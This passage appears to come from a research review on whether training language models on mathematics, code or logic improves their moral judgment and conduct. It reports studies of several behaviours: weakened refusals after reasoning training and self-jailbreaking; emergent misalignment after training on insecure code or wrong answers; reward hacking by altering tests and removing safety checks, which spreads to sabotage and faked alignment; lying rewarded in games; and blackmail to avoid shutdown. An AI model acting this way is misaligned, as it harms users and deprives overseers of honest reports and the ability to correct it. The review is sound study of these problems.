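If mathematics strengthened reasoning in general, logic puzzles should be among the first tasks to benefit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters RL on 5,000 problems from one of four fields and tested it on all four. The logic problems described an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the model had to work out who was who. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

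| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Each of the four kinds of training greatly improved the model's performance on mathematics. Training on problems about liars and truth-tellers helped almost as much as training on mathematics itself. But the model improved at logic and puzzles mainly when it was trained on the same kind of problem. It solved 97.7% of the logic problems after RL on logic, compared with 30.3% after RL on mathematics.

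Yang and colleagues suggest that almost any RL could bring out the model's mathematical ability because it had read a lot of mathematics in pretraining, whereas it had seen few puzzles of these kinds. Some of the gains may again come from learning to answer properly. On the four-choice science test, the model started at about 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and training on mathematics raised its score only to 19.6%.

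Training on mathematics could undo other learning. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but only 25.4% after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. Mixing the two subjects in training avoided most of the drop.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory of formal discipline. A puzzle about liars and truth-tellers has definite rules and a single answer, so it is much closer to mathematics than a quarrel between a tenant and an agent is. If training on mathematics improves performance on these puzzles so little, there is little reason to expect it to improve a model's judgment of such quarrels.

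### From murder mysteries to mathematics

Training in social skills might also improve mathematical ability. In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on murder-mystery games. Each player is controlled by a model and has a character with a secret history. The players talk, look for clues and finally vote on who the murderer is. The murderer wins unless the vote identifies them, in which case the other players win.

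A game gives only one result after many moves, so it is hard to tell which moves were good. MARO (Multi-Agent Reward Optimization) labels every move by a winner as good and every move by a loser as bad. It also balances the two sides so that the model doesn't learn mainly from whichever role wins more easily.

After training on the more complicated games, the model's score rose from 37.4% to 42.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 55.4% to 59.4% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Simpler games helped less. Cai and colleagues conclude that the planning and reasoning that social life requires also help with mathematics.

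However, the starting scores in the MARO experiment were suspiciously low. Hou and colleagues measured 63.6% on MATH-500 and 88.6% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B, the same model without instruction training. The instruction-trained model in the MARO experiment was therefore probably failing many problems that it could have passed with different prompts or scoring. After the MARO training, it answered 26 more MATH-500 problems correctly, and some of this gain may come from its slightly better instruction following.

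The games may not have improved the model's social judgment. Another model rated the trained model higher for communication and for playing its character. But when the trained model played the innocent characters against an untrained murderer, they won 26% of the simpler games and 43% of the complicated ones, compared with 41% and 58% when the untrained model played them. Cai and colleagues attribute the innocent side's losses to murderers who had become more skilful, but that can't explain these losses, because this murderer had not been trained.

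The murderers did improve in the complicated games, where their share of wins against untrained opponents rose from 42% to 53%. The model that got better at mathematics had been rewarded for lying whenever a lie helped it escape the vote. Cai and colleagues describe the training as overcoming the model's "honesty bias", and warn that the same skills could help a model manipulate its users.

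## Moral reasoning and refusals after training on mathematics or code

A few experiments come closer to measuring moral judgment and conduct. Researchers trained models on code, mathematics or logic, then asked them moral questions or sent them harmful requests. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a model trained on code gave better answers to moral questions, but in several others, models trained on mathematics became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

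### Code after compassion

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) examines whether values that a model picks up in mid-training survive later training. The researchers started with a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whose mid-training had included 3,000 artificial texts about compassion for animals. They used SFT to train one copy on 5,000 coding examples and another on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarising passages, and kept the other settings identical. They also trained copies with RL, using 1,500 prompts of each kind.

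One of their tests covers compassion for animals, with questions such as how a farmer should deal with several hundred wild horses that are damaging the pasture. The other covers moral reasoning under uncertainty more broadly. In one of its questions, someone admits to snapping at a grandmother with dementia who keeps repeating herself. A single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded every answer. These are the average scores, in per cent:

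| Later training | Moral reasoning, English | Moral reasoning, three languages | Compassion for animals, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | Not tested | 60.2 |
| SFT on code | 71.9 | 51.2 | 65.2 |
| SFT on helpfulness | 46.4 | 52.3 | 35.7 |
| RL on code | Not reported | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| RL on helpfulness | Not reported | 28.0 | 15.4 |

On the English moral-reasoning questions, the model with SFT on code scored 13.9 points higher than the starting model. Taken alone, this directly supports the claim that such training improves judgment. The difference was probably statistically significant, although Seawell and colleagues did not test this. If the scores varied about as much as they did on the animal questions, the difference would be roughly four standard errors.

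The more serious problem is that the English result did not repeat. The coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points in the English-only test, but by only 2.8 points on the English questions in the three-language test, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Both tests had 67 English questions. The researchers averaged five rounds of answers in the first test and three in the second, but that difference can't plausibly explain such a large change.

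They attribute the tie across the three languages mainly to Hindi, where the coding model was 5.3 points behind. It replied in Hindi more often than the helpfulness model did, and both models wrote Hindi badly. The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. The coding model led by only 2.8 points in English and was 0.8 points behind in Malay, so the average difference was (2.8 − 5.3 − 0.8) / 3 = −1.1 points. If it had led by 25.5 points in English, it would have finished about 6.5 points ahead on average, even with its poor results in Hindi.

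### Improvement or less damage

Training on code may have improved the model's moral reasoning, or it may only have overwritten less of what the model already knew than training on helpful answers did. Seawell and colleagues favour the second explanation for compassion. Helpful answers often contain advice and opinions, so training on them may change the same parts of the network that produce moral answers, while training on code mostly changes other parts. If so, the dot product of the gradients for code and for moral questions would be close to zero, but the researchers did not measure this.

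The compassion scores after SFT fit this reading fairly well. In English, the coding model scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the starting model's 60.2% (p = 0.31). But on the full set of 114 questions in many languages, it scored significantly higher than the starting model, so training on code may have helped a little.

The RL results fit neither reading. RL on code did not preserve the compassion score but cut it from 60.2% to 30.3%, although RL on helpfulness cut it further. Unlike in the usual RL for mathematics, models trained on human preferences graded the attempts, and the researchers used a different grader for each kind of training.

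Another possible explanation is that SFT on helpfulness damaged the model generally. When someone asked how to respond to a distressed colleague whom everyone was blaming for a mistake, the helpfulness model replied with jargon about "hierarchical placement studies". Two of the 20 answers the researchers checked for quality were incoherent. On the compassion test's control questions, the helpfulness model scored 22%, compared with 56% for the starting model and 78% for the coding model. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect a broad loss of ability. They also note that Dolly, the dataset they used for SFT on helpfulness, contains errors and badly written answers.

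The coding model may have benefited from learning to structure its answers. The starting model tended to slip into role play, whereas the coding model often listed options with the benefits and difficulties of each. A grader can reward such a list for being open about trade-offs even if the model has not weighed them well. The coding model's largest lead over the helpfulness model in English was on openness about trade-offs, at 69.6% to 24.0%. It did worse on intellectual humility, at 40.0% to 73.3%.

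Another group trained on mathematics or random web pages would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment used one small model and one automated judge, and its English results are inconsistent, so it is weak evidence that code improves moral reasoning. It is somewhat better evidence that a little SFT on code does less harm than SFT on Dolly.

### More harmful answers after mathematics and logic

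Other experiments found that training on reasoning can weaken a model's refusals. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, call this reasoning-induced misalignment. They used SFT to train eight post-trained models, of 1 billion to 56 billion parameters, on each of three sets of mathematics problems separately. They then sent the models 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI collection, on topics such as fraud and malware. GPT-4.1 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or higher as harmful.

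The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points after training on 401 arithmetic calculations and by 1.0 points after training on 500 mathematics problems of more varied kinds. It rose by about 5 points after training on about 7,400 school word problems. The results varied widely between models. Of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, harmful answers increased in 13, decreased in 10 and stayed the same in one.

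Yan and colleagues suggest that harder problems do more damage. But the word problems are at elementary-school level, and many of the 500 varied problems are harder. The models also trained on about 22,000 word-problem examples (three passes through 7,400 problems), compared with 3,500 varied examples (seven passes through 500), so the amount of training could explain the difference in damage.

The team also tried logic and commonsense reasoning on four of the models, and measured harmful answers with two more collections of requests. The table gives the average change for those four models, in percentage points:

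| Training data | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +1.6 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
| Varied mathematics | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| School word problems | +6.5 | +5.6 | +3.9 |
| Logic | +5.8 | +10.3 | +10.9 |
| Common sense | +3.1 | +5.2 | +4.9 |

The logic exercises are about as close to pure training in deduction as a model can get. They use premises about invented creatures, such as "Each zumpus is an impus", and the model learns to derive a conclusion step by step. If practice in deduction improved conduct in general, this training should have made harmful answers rarer, or at least no more common. The AgentHarm figures are the least precise because that test has only 52 requests, so a single answer shifts a model's score by about two points.

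### Mathematics, long reasoning or any fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on ordinary material can also weaken refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on general instructions with harmless answers. They used Dolly, the dataset used to train the helpfulness model in the compassion experiment, and Alpaca, a similar dataset. Both models complied with substantially more harmful requests after training on either dataset.

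Chance also affected the results. With different random seeds but the same data and settings, one model complied with 73% to 82% of the requests. Changes of about one point, like those that Yan and colleagues found after training on arithmetic, could easily be noise.

To check whether fine-tuning alone explained their results, Yan and colleagues rewrote the school word problems. They kept each story but replaced the calculation with a question that the model could answer by copying. For example, instead of working out how many clips Natalia sold, the model had to say what she sold. Harmful answers fell by an average of 0.05 points after this training, but rose by 5.3 points after training on the original problems.

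In the two models with the largest increases, training on copying alone raised harmful answers by 7 and 13 points, so most of the increase probably had little to do with calculation. But in all eight models, training on the original problems raised harmful answers by 3 to 11 points more than copying did. Something about the worked solutions therefore seems to matter. It may not be the mathematics, since training on logic and common sense had similar effects, and the solutions were also longer than the copied answers.

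Long reasoning may also contribute to harmful answers. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and other reasoning, all with thinking traces. Harmful answers on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

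After this training, the two models wrote a thinking trace for 46% and 60% of the harmful requests. About 40% of the answers with a trace were harmful, compared with 2% and 4% of those without one. The difference may partly be a selection effect, because the requests that led to long thinking may have been ones the models were more likely to answer even without it.

The team then trained the smaller Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary step-by-step mathematics solutions without marked thinking traces. Its rate of harmful answers rose 2.7 percentage points to 12.7%. This suggests that mathematics alone did little damage, but the control changed both the problems and the format of the solutions, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The model's scores on reasoning tests also fell.

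Training on the original examples did not increase harmful answers in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3 4B or Mistral's Ministral 3 3B. Gemma's rate of harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0%. The larger Qwen model almost never wrote thinking traces after the training, which fits the idea that long thinking contributes to weaker refusals.

But the length of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues prepared two versions of the same long mathematics solutions, similar in length. One contained mental shortcuts, such as accepting a first answer without checking it, and the other avoided them. Harmful answers increased in all eight models after training on the version with shortcuts. After training on the version without them, harmful answers decreased in five models but rose by 29 points in another. The kind of reasoning in a solution may therefore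 matter more than its subject or length.

### Whether RL avoids the loss

RL trains a model on its own attempts, so it may disturb refusals less, just as it disturbs other skills less. Fraser and colleagues found a similar effect in fine-tuning without RL, where a model complied with far fewer harmful requests after training on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions than after training on the original answers.

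Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code left the harmfulness of models' answers essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning increased it. Other teams had trained the fine-tuned models on different examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

They also offer a mathematical argument. For a given request, let s be the probability that a type of answer is safe and g the probability that it earns the reward. Under their assumptions, RL multiplies the frequency of each type of answer by a weight w and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1:

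w = exp(g / β)

change in the rate of safe answers ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

Here β controls how strongly the procedure keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the covariance Cov(s, w) measures whether safe answers tend to get higher or lower weights than unsafe ones. If safety and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the rate of safe answers does not change. A request for help with fraud has no correct mathematical answer, so every type of answer gets the same weight.

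The argument treats each request separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. A training step on an algebra problem can therefore change the model's answer to a request for which it was never rewarded. After training on mathematics or code, a model may even reason its way out of a refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports this in some models trained only with RL. RL seems less risky than SFT on another model's solutions, but it does not guarantee that a model will still refuse the requests it refused before.

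### Why reasoning and refusal might interfere

Yan and colleagues propose that reasoning and refusal compete for the same neurons. They identified the neurons most closely associated with refusing, then switched them off while the models did mathematics. Accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

To follow the competition during training, they measured how much these neurons' activity shrank on harmful requests (a) and how much it grew on mathematics (b). They combined the two as follows:

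reciprocal activation shift = 2ab / (a + b)

This measure is large only when both changes are large. If a and b are both 0.4, it is 0.4, but if a is 0.8 and b is 0.01, it is only about 0.02. Its correlation with the increase in harmful answers averaged 0.65 across four models but ranged from 0.30 to 0.89, and each correlation came from only a few points in training. The average correlation for the growth on mathematics alone was nearly as high, at 0.54, so the evidence for competition in particular is modest.

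Zhu and colleagues looked for directions in the network's internal activity instead of individual neurons. They found one direction that separated refusing from complying and another that separated correct from incorrect reasoning. In the layers they studied most closely, the two were slightly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.13, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. Changes that improve reasoning might therefore move a model slightly away from refusing, although most of the change would be unrelated to refusal.

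### The safety tax

Developers can restore refusals with further training, but this can damage reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another team had made from Qwen-32B-Instruct by SFT on long solutions. They gave it more SFT on 1,000 examples of refusals. One set contained direct refusals with a short, fixed thinking trace, and the other contained long reasoning about safety. This is how the models did on 1,000 harmful requests and three reasoning tests:

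| Model | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Then trained on long safety reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training the model on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left it worse at reasoning than the original model. The training data repeated the same short thinking trace 1,000 times, which may have taught the model to stop reasoning. Training on long safety reasoning reduced accuracy less but restored only part of the lost safety.

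Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other reasoning models made from the same original model. One was LIMO, whose non-mathematical reasoning had improved in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but whose rate of harmful answers was 29.5%, compared with 16.7% for the original model. Training on direct refusals again restored safety but weakened reasoning, while training on long safety reasoning did not reduce LIMO's harmful answers at all.

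Later work suggests that the trade-off, which seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues, can be avoided. Yong and Bach mixed safety examples into the reasoning training itself instead of adding them afterwards. With as few as 50 such examples, a 7-billion-parameter model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning scores. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that refining the safety examples to fit the model's own distribution of answers preserved reasoning and made the model at least as safe as ordinary SFT did.

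### A penalty for moving away from refusal

Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during reasoning training, without training the model on any refusals. Let S be the direction from complying towards refusing in one layer. As the model trains, the method compares that layer's activity, h, with what the original model would have produced for the same input:

d = (h_new − h_original) · S

total loss = ordinary loss + γ × average of d² over the chosen layers

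The number γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the team used 0.5. Suppose a layer has only two values and S is (0.6, 0.8). If training changes the layer's activity by (−2, 1), then d = −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, and the penalty is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. A larger change of (4, −3) gives d = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the penalty is zero, because it doesn't apply to changes that leave refusal unaffected.

With the penalty, harmful answers fell from 20.3% to 10.0% in the smaller Qwen model and from 25.3% to 11.3% in the larger one, close to the original models' rates. The models scored two to four points lower than the originals on graduate-level science questions, but about the same or better in competition mathematics.

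These results may be somewhat too favourable. In the smaller model, penalising the layers the team first chose left 18.7% of answers harmful, so they extended the penalty to more layers until the rate came back down. They measured that rate on the same 300 requests they used for the final result.

The penalty also worked differently in the two models. The smaller model wrote a thinking trace for every request, and only 10% of its answers were harmful. The larger model wrote traces for 18% of requests instead of 60%, but about 40% of its answers with a trace were still harmful. The penalty restored the larger model's refusals mostly by reducing how often it wrote a trace.

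### What refusals measure

Training that makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests may leave intact its ability to recognise them as harmful, which is a basic part of moral judgment. When Yong and Bach asked reasoning models directly whether harmful requests were safe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. Zhu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy from the trained models' internal activity. Harmful requests like these are usually easy to recognise, however, so the results don't show whether the models' judgment of difficult cases changed.

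Refusing is not always the better choice. When someone asked what "the f word" is in Spanish, for example, Huang and colleagues' automated judge counted a correct answer as harmful. HEx-PHI also includes requests for tailored financial advice and help with political campaigns, which a company might forbid for legal or commercial reasons. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the drop to 0.8% harmful answers after training on direct refusals doesn't show that the model had learned when to refuse.

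Refusal tests would also miss the conduct of the letting agency's model. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) comes closer to measuring such conduct, using constructed work tasks in which the model may use some resources but not others. Under restricted permission, the model completed the task within the rules in 72.9% of attempts before RL. After RL that rewarded only task success, the figure fell to 25.0%. When the researchers also penalized rule-breaking, it rose to 91.7%, and the model got more legitimate work done than before RL.

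These tasks were not mathematics problems, but a program could check the results in much the same way. The letting agency's model might behave badly in a similar way if its developer rewarded it only for the money it recovers.

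## What models learn from the conduct shown in code and mathematics

A worked solution shows how to solve a problem, but it also shows how its author treats the person who asked. For example, a programmer can warn a user about a weakness in the code or keep quiet about it. Training on code and mathematics can therefore change a model's conduct through the behaviour in the examples as well as the reasoning. Human pupils, such as those in Harold Fawcett's geometry class, probably learn from both too.

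### Insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported using SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, with answers that contained security flaws the users had not asked for and were not told about. When the researchers then asked the model about matters unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread of bad behaviour from one narrow area of training to many others. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026.

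How often the model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, it was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. When Betley's team reworded the eight questions to resemble coding tasks, the rate on them rose to 65%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

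Betley's team also trained models on two comparison datasets:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the model learns to write | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a program | Code with an undisclosed flaw | About 20% |
| Secure | Help with the same program | Sound code | Close to zero |
| Educational | Flawed code, for example for a class on security | The same flawed code | Close to zero |

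The first two models both learned to write Python in answer to the same requests, so training on code did not in itself cause the bad answers. (Training on correct mathematics can still weaken a model's refusals, but complying with a harmful request is different from volunteering harm.) But the two models learned from different programs, so training on flawed code might cause bad answers whatever the reason for writing it. The educational dataset tests this, because its answers are the same as in the insecure dataset and only the requests differ. A helpful assistant would give a teacher flawed code for a lesson, but only a careless or hostile one would put the same code in a customer's program without saying so.

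### Why the request matters

A rough calculation shows how identical answers could have such different effects. Suppose a model has learned to imitate many kinds of author, and that after ordinary training it gives a helpful author a weight of 99% and a malicious one 1%. Suppose also that a helpful author leaves an undisclosed flaw in 2% of programs, and a malicious one in 80%. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the malicious author after one flawed program is:

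(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 29%

If the user asked for flawed code, both authors might supply it 80% of the time. The program then does not help to tell them apart, so the weight on the malicious author stays at 1%. If the user did not ask for flaws, a sound program lowers that weight to about 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule. But SFT penalises a model for giving the training answers a low probability, and imitating a malicious author is one way to make undisclosed flaws more probable.

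The educational comparison gave a less clear result when Dubiński and colleagues repeated it. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers added wording like that of the training requests, about preparing materials for a class and having legitimate purposes, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with or without this wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misaligned answers.

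For GPT-4.1, then, the stated purpose seems to have confined some of the damage to certain contexts instead of preventing it. This weakens the conclusion that apparent intent explains everything, but not the conclusion that learning to write sound code is harmless in this respect.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared models trained on insecure code with ones trained on secure code by giving them 240 unfinished sentences and having another model score the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

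GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. This result may understate how widely the effect occurs, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original study also found a pronounced effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The models usually learned to write insecure code before their other answers got worse. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can mostly avoid the problem by stopping training early. This advice is useful, but those checkpoints may still have some misalignment that was too small to be statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein also had to test for misalignment to identify which checkpoints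 were safe.

Stopping early worked much less well for reckless medical advice. All 12 models trained on it became misaligned on the same sentences, and none could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Thorndike would have expected this, because bad medical advice resembles other ways of harming people much more than bad code does.

### Wrong answers in mathematics

Training on wrong answers in mathematics can have the same effect, depending on how they are wrong. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including mathematics, health and car maintenance. For each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer in one field.

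Training on wrong answers made the model misaligned in every field, to a similar degree, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. For example, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for ways to get money quickly. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment in any field.

Ordinary mistakes seem to be much less harmful. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions, which people had written naturally. Some models trained on human writing gave misaligned answers, but mainly when their output had also become incoherent. Among checkpoints that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. This fits the idea that the model learns the apparent character of the writer and not just the errors. The comparison does not prove that idea,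 because the human answers also differed from the synthetic ones in style and source.

### Villains in the training data

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, each a direction in that activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had increased most after training on wrong answers. They then added each one to the original model's activity to see whether the model's answers became misaligned.

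The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models improved their answers. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, including sarcasm in long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

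Wang and colleagues think that models learn many such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the ones who would give wrong answers, along with the rest of their behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this account is right, the harm comes from associations in human writing, which the mathematics or code only activates.

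Wang and colleagues reversed much of the damage to the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by giving it only 35 more training steps on secure code, with four examples in each. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Here, training on code improved a model's answers about how to treat people. However, training on correct health advice also lowered the rate, to 0.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on code.

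The recovery may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the models then answered the standard questions almost perfectly. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the original training, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, a low rate but about ten times the rate without that request.

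### Cheating on coding tasks

Developers are more likely to reward bad conduct by accident than to train a model on sabotage deliberately. This can happen because RL for code usually relies on automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass a test without solving the problem. It might change the test, skip it or write in the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family. Both were trained on the same kinds of programming problem, but one had a weak grader that missed cheating and the other had a strict grader that caught it. By the end of training, the model with the weak grader cheated about 80% of the time, while the other almost never did.

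Neither version gave misaligned answers to the usual questions. But the cheating version more often claimed to have used tools it did not have, and was more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Over the same training, the strictly graded version became less likely to make such false claims about tools. Since the problems were alike, the difference must have come from the conduct the grader rewarded. The result also suggests that training a model to program honestly can improve one kind of honesty elsewhere, though this was a preliminary study of a single pair of models.

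In November 2025, Anthropic reported a broader spread of misconduct from coding. It trained models with RL on coding tasks from its real training programme, after making sure the models knew ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat also became more likely to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and feign agreement with their developers' aims. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later safety training on conversations removed the misalignment in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted on its own.

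One of Anthropic's remedies also tests whether apparent intent matters. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, which reduced the spread of misconduct beyond the coding tasks by 75% to 90%. The model could still cheat on those tasks, but cheating with permission is not a sign of dishonesty, just as writing flawed code for a security class is not sabotage.

The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and got mixed results. The models reliably learned to cheat, but they became misaligned in other ways only in some runs, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Models can also learn to cheat before RL begins. In *Countdown-Code*, an experiment in which models solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, they learned to cheat when just 1% of the fine-tuning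 examples showed cheating. Later RL strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task.

Easy grading attracts developers to mathematics and code, but a grader that checks only the result can reward dishonest work along with honest work.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

If models learn conduct from characters in text, developers could give them better characters to learn from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted.

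They then gave each model situations in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid a shutdown, and asked it to choose between two actions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but were not based on the second set.

| Text about AI | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
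|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples helped more than removing discussion of AI. After all four models had gone through the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the last model still made misaligned choices less often than the first (9% of the time, compared with 34%). However, its average score on seven tests of general ability was about 4 percentage points lower.

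These are very large effects for 1% of the text, but the models only had to choose between two written options, which is very different from acting. The researchers could also afford to train only one model of each kind. The extra documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on bad examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model about the size of o4-mini on the same documents. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. On questions like Tice's, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on the good documents first and the one trained on the bad documents last. On most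 conversational tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and on tests of independent action the three copies did not differ significantly overall.

This experiment also provides some of the most direct evidence that practice on mathematics and code can improve a model's moral answers. The copies' scores improved on every conversational test except one during the final RL stage, which included no safety training. The tests covered deception of users, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and concern for people's long-term well-being in hard cases.

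Still, there was no comparison with RL on other subjects, so the improvement might have come from learning to think before answering or from recognising the tests. The exception was a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, which is closer to conduct than most of the other tests.

### Giving advice and giving reasons

Training directly on moral questions produced clearer improvements. Anthropic had found that some of its models would act unethically in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option 22% of the time across three such tests.

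Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate at which the model gave in only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset, of only 3 million tokens, worked as well. In its examples a person, rather than the model, faces a dilemma and asks for advice on reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. A letting agent, for instance, might ask whether he could stall a tenant past a deadline. Practice at advising other people improved the model's own choices, at least in fictional tests, although surveys of ethics professors have found little sign that skill in moral argument improves conduct.

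The misalignment rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude made the examples by drafting answers and then rewriting them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons in the answers made the difference. That is plausible, but rewriting may also have changed what the answers recommended, so the comparison can't show that the reasons were responsible.

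Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through RL aimed at harmlessness. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from other examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. The effects of RL on moral behaviour can also generalise widely. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved results on dozens of tests, including some outside the fields used in training.

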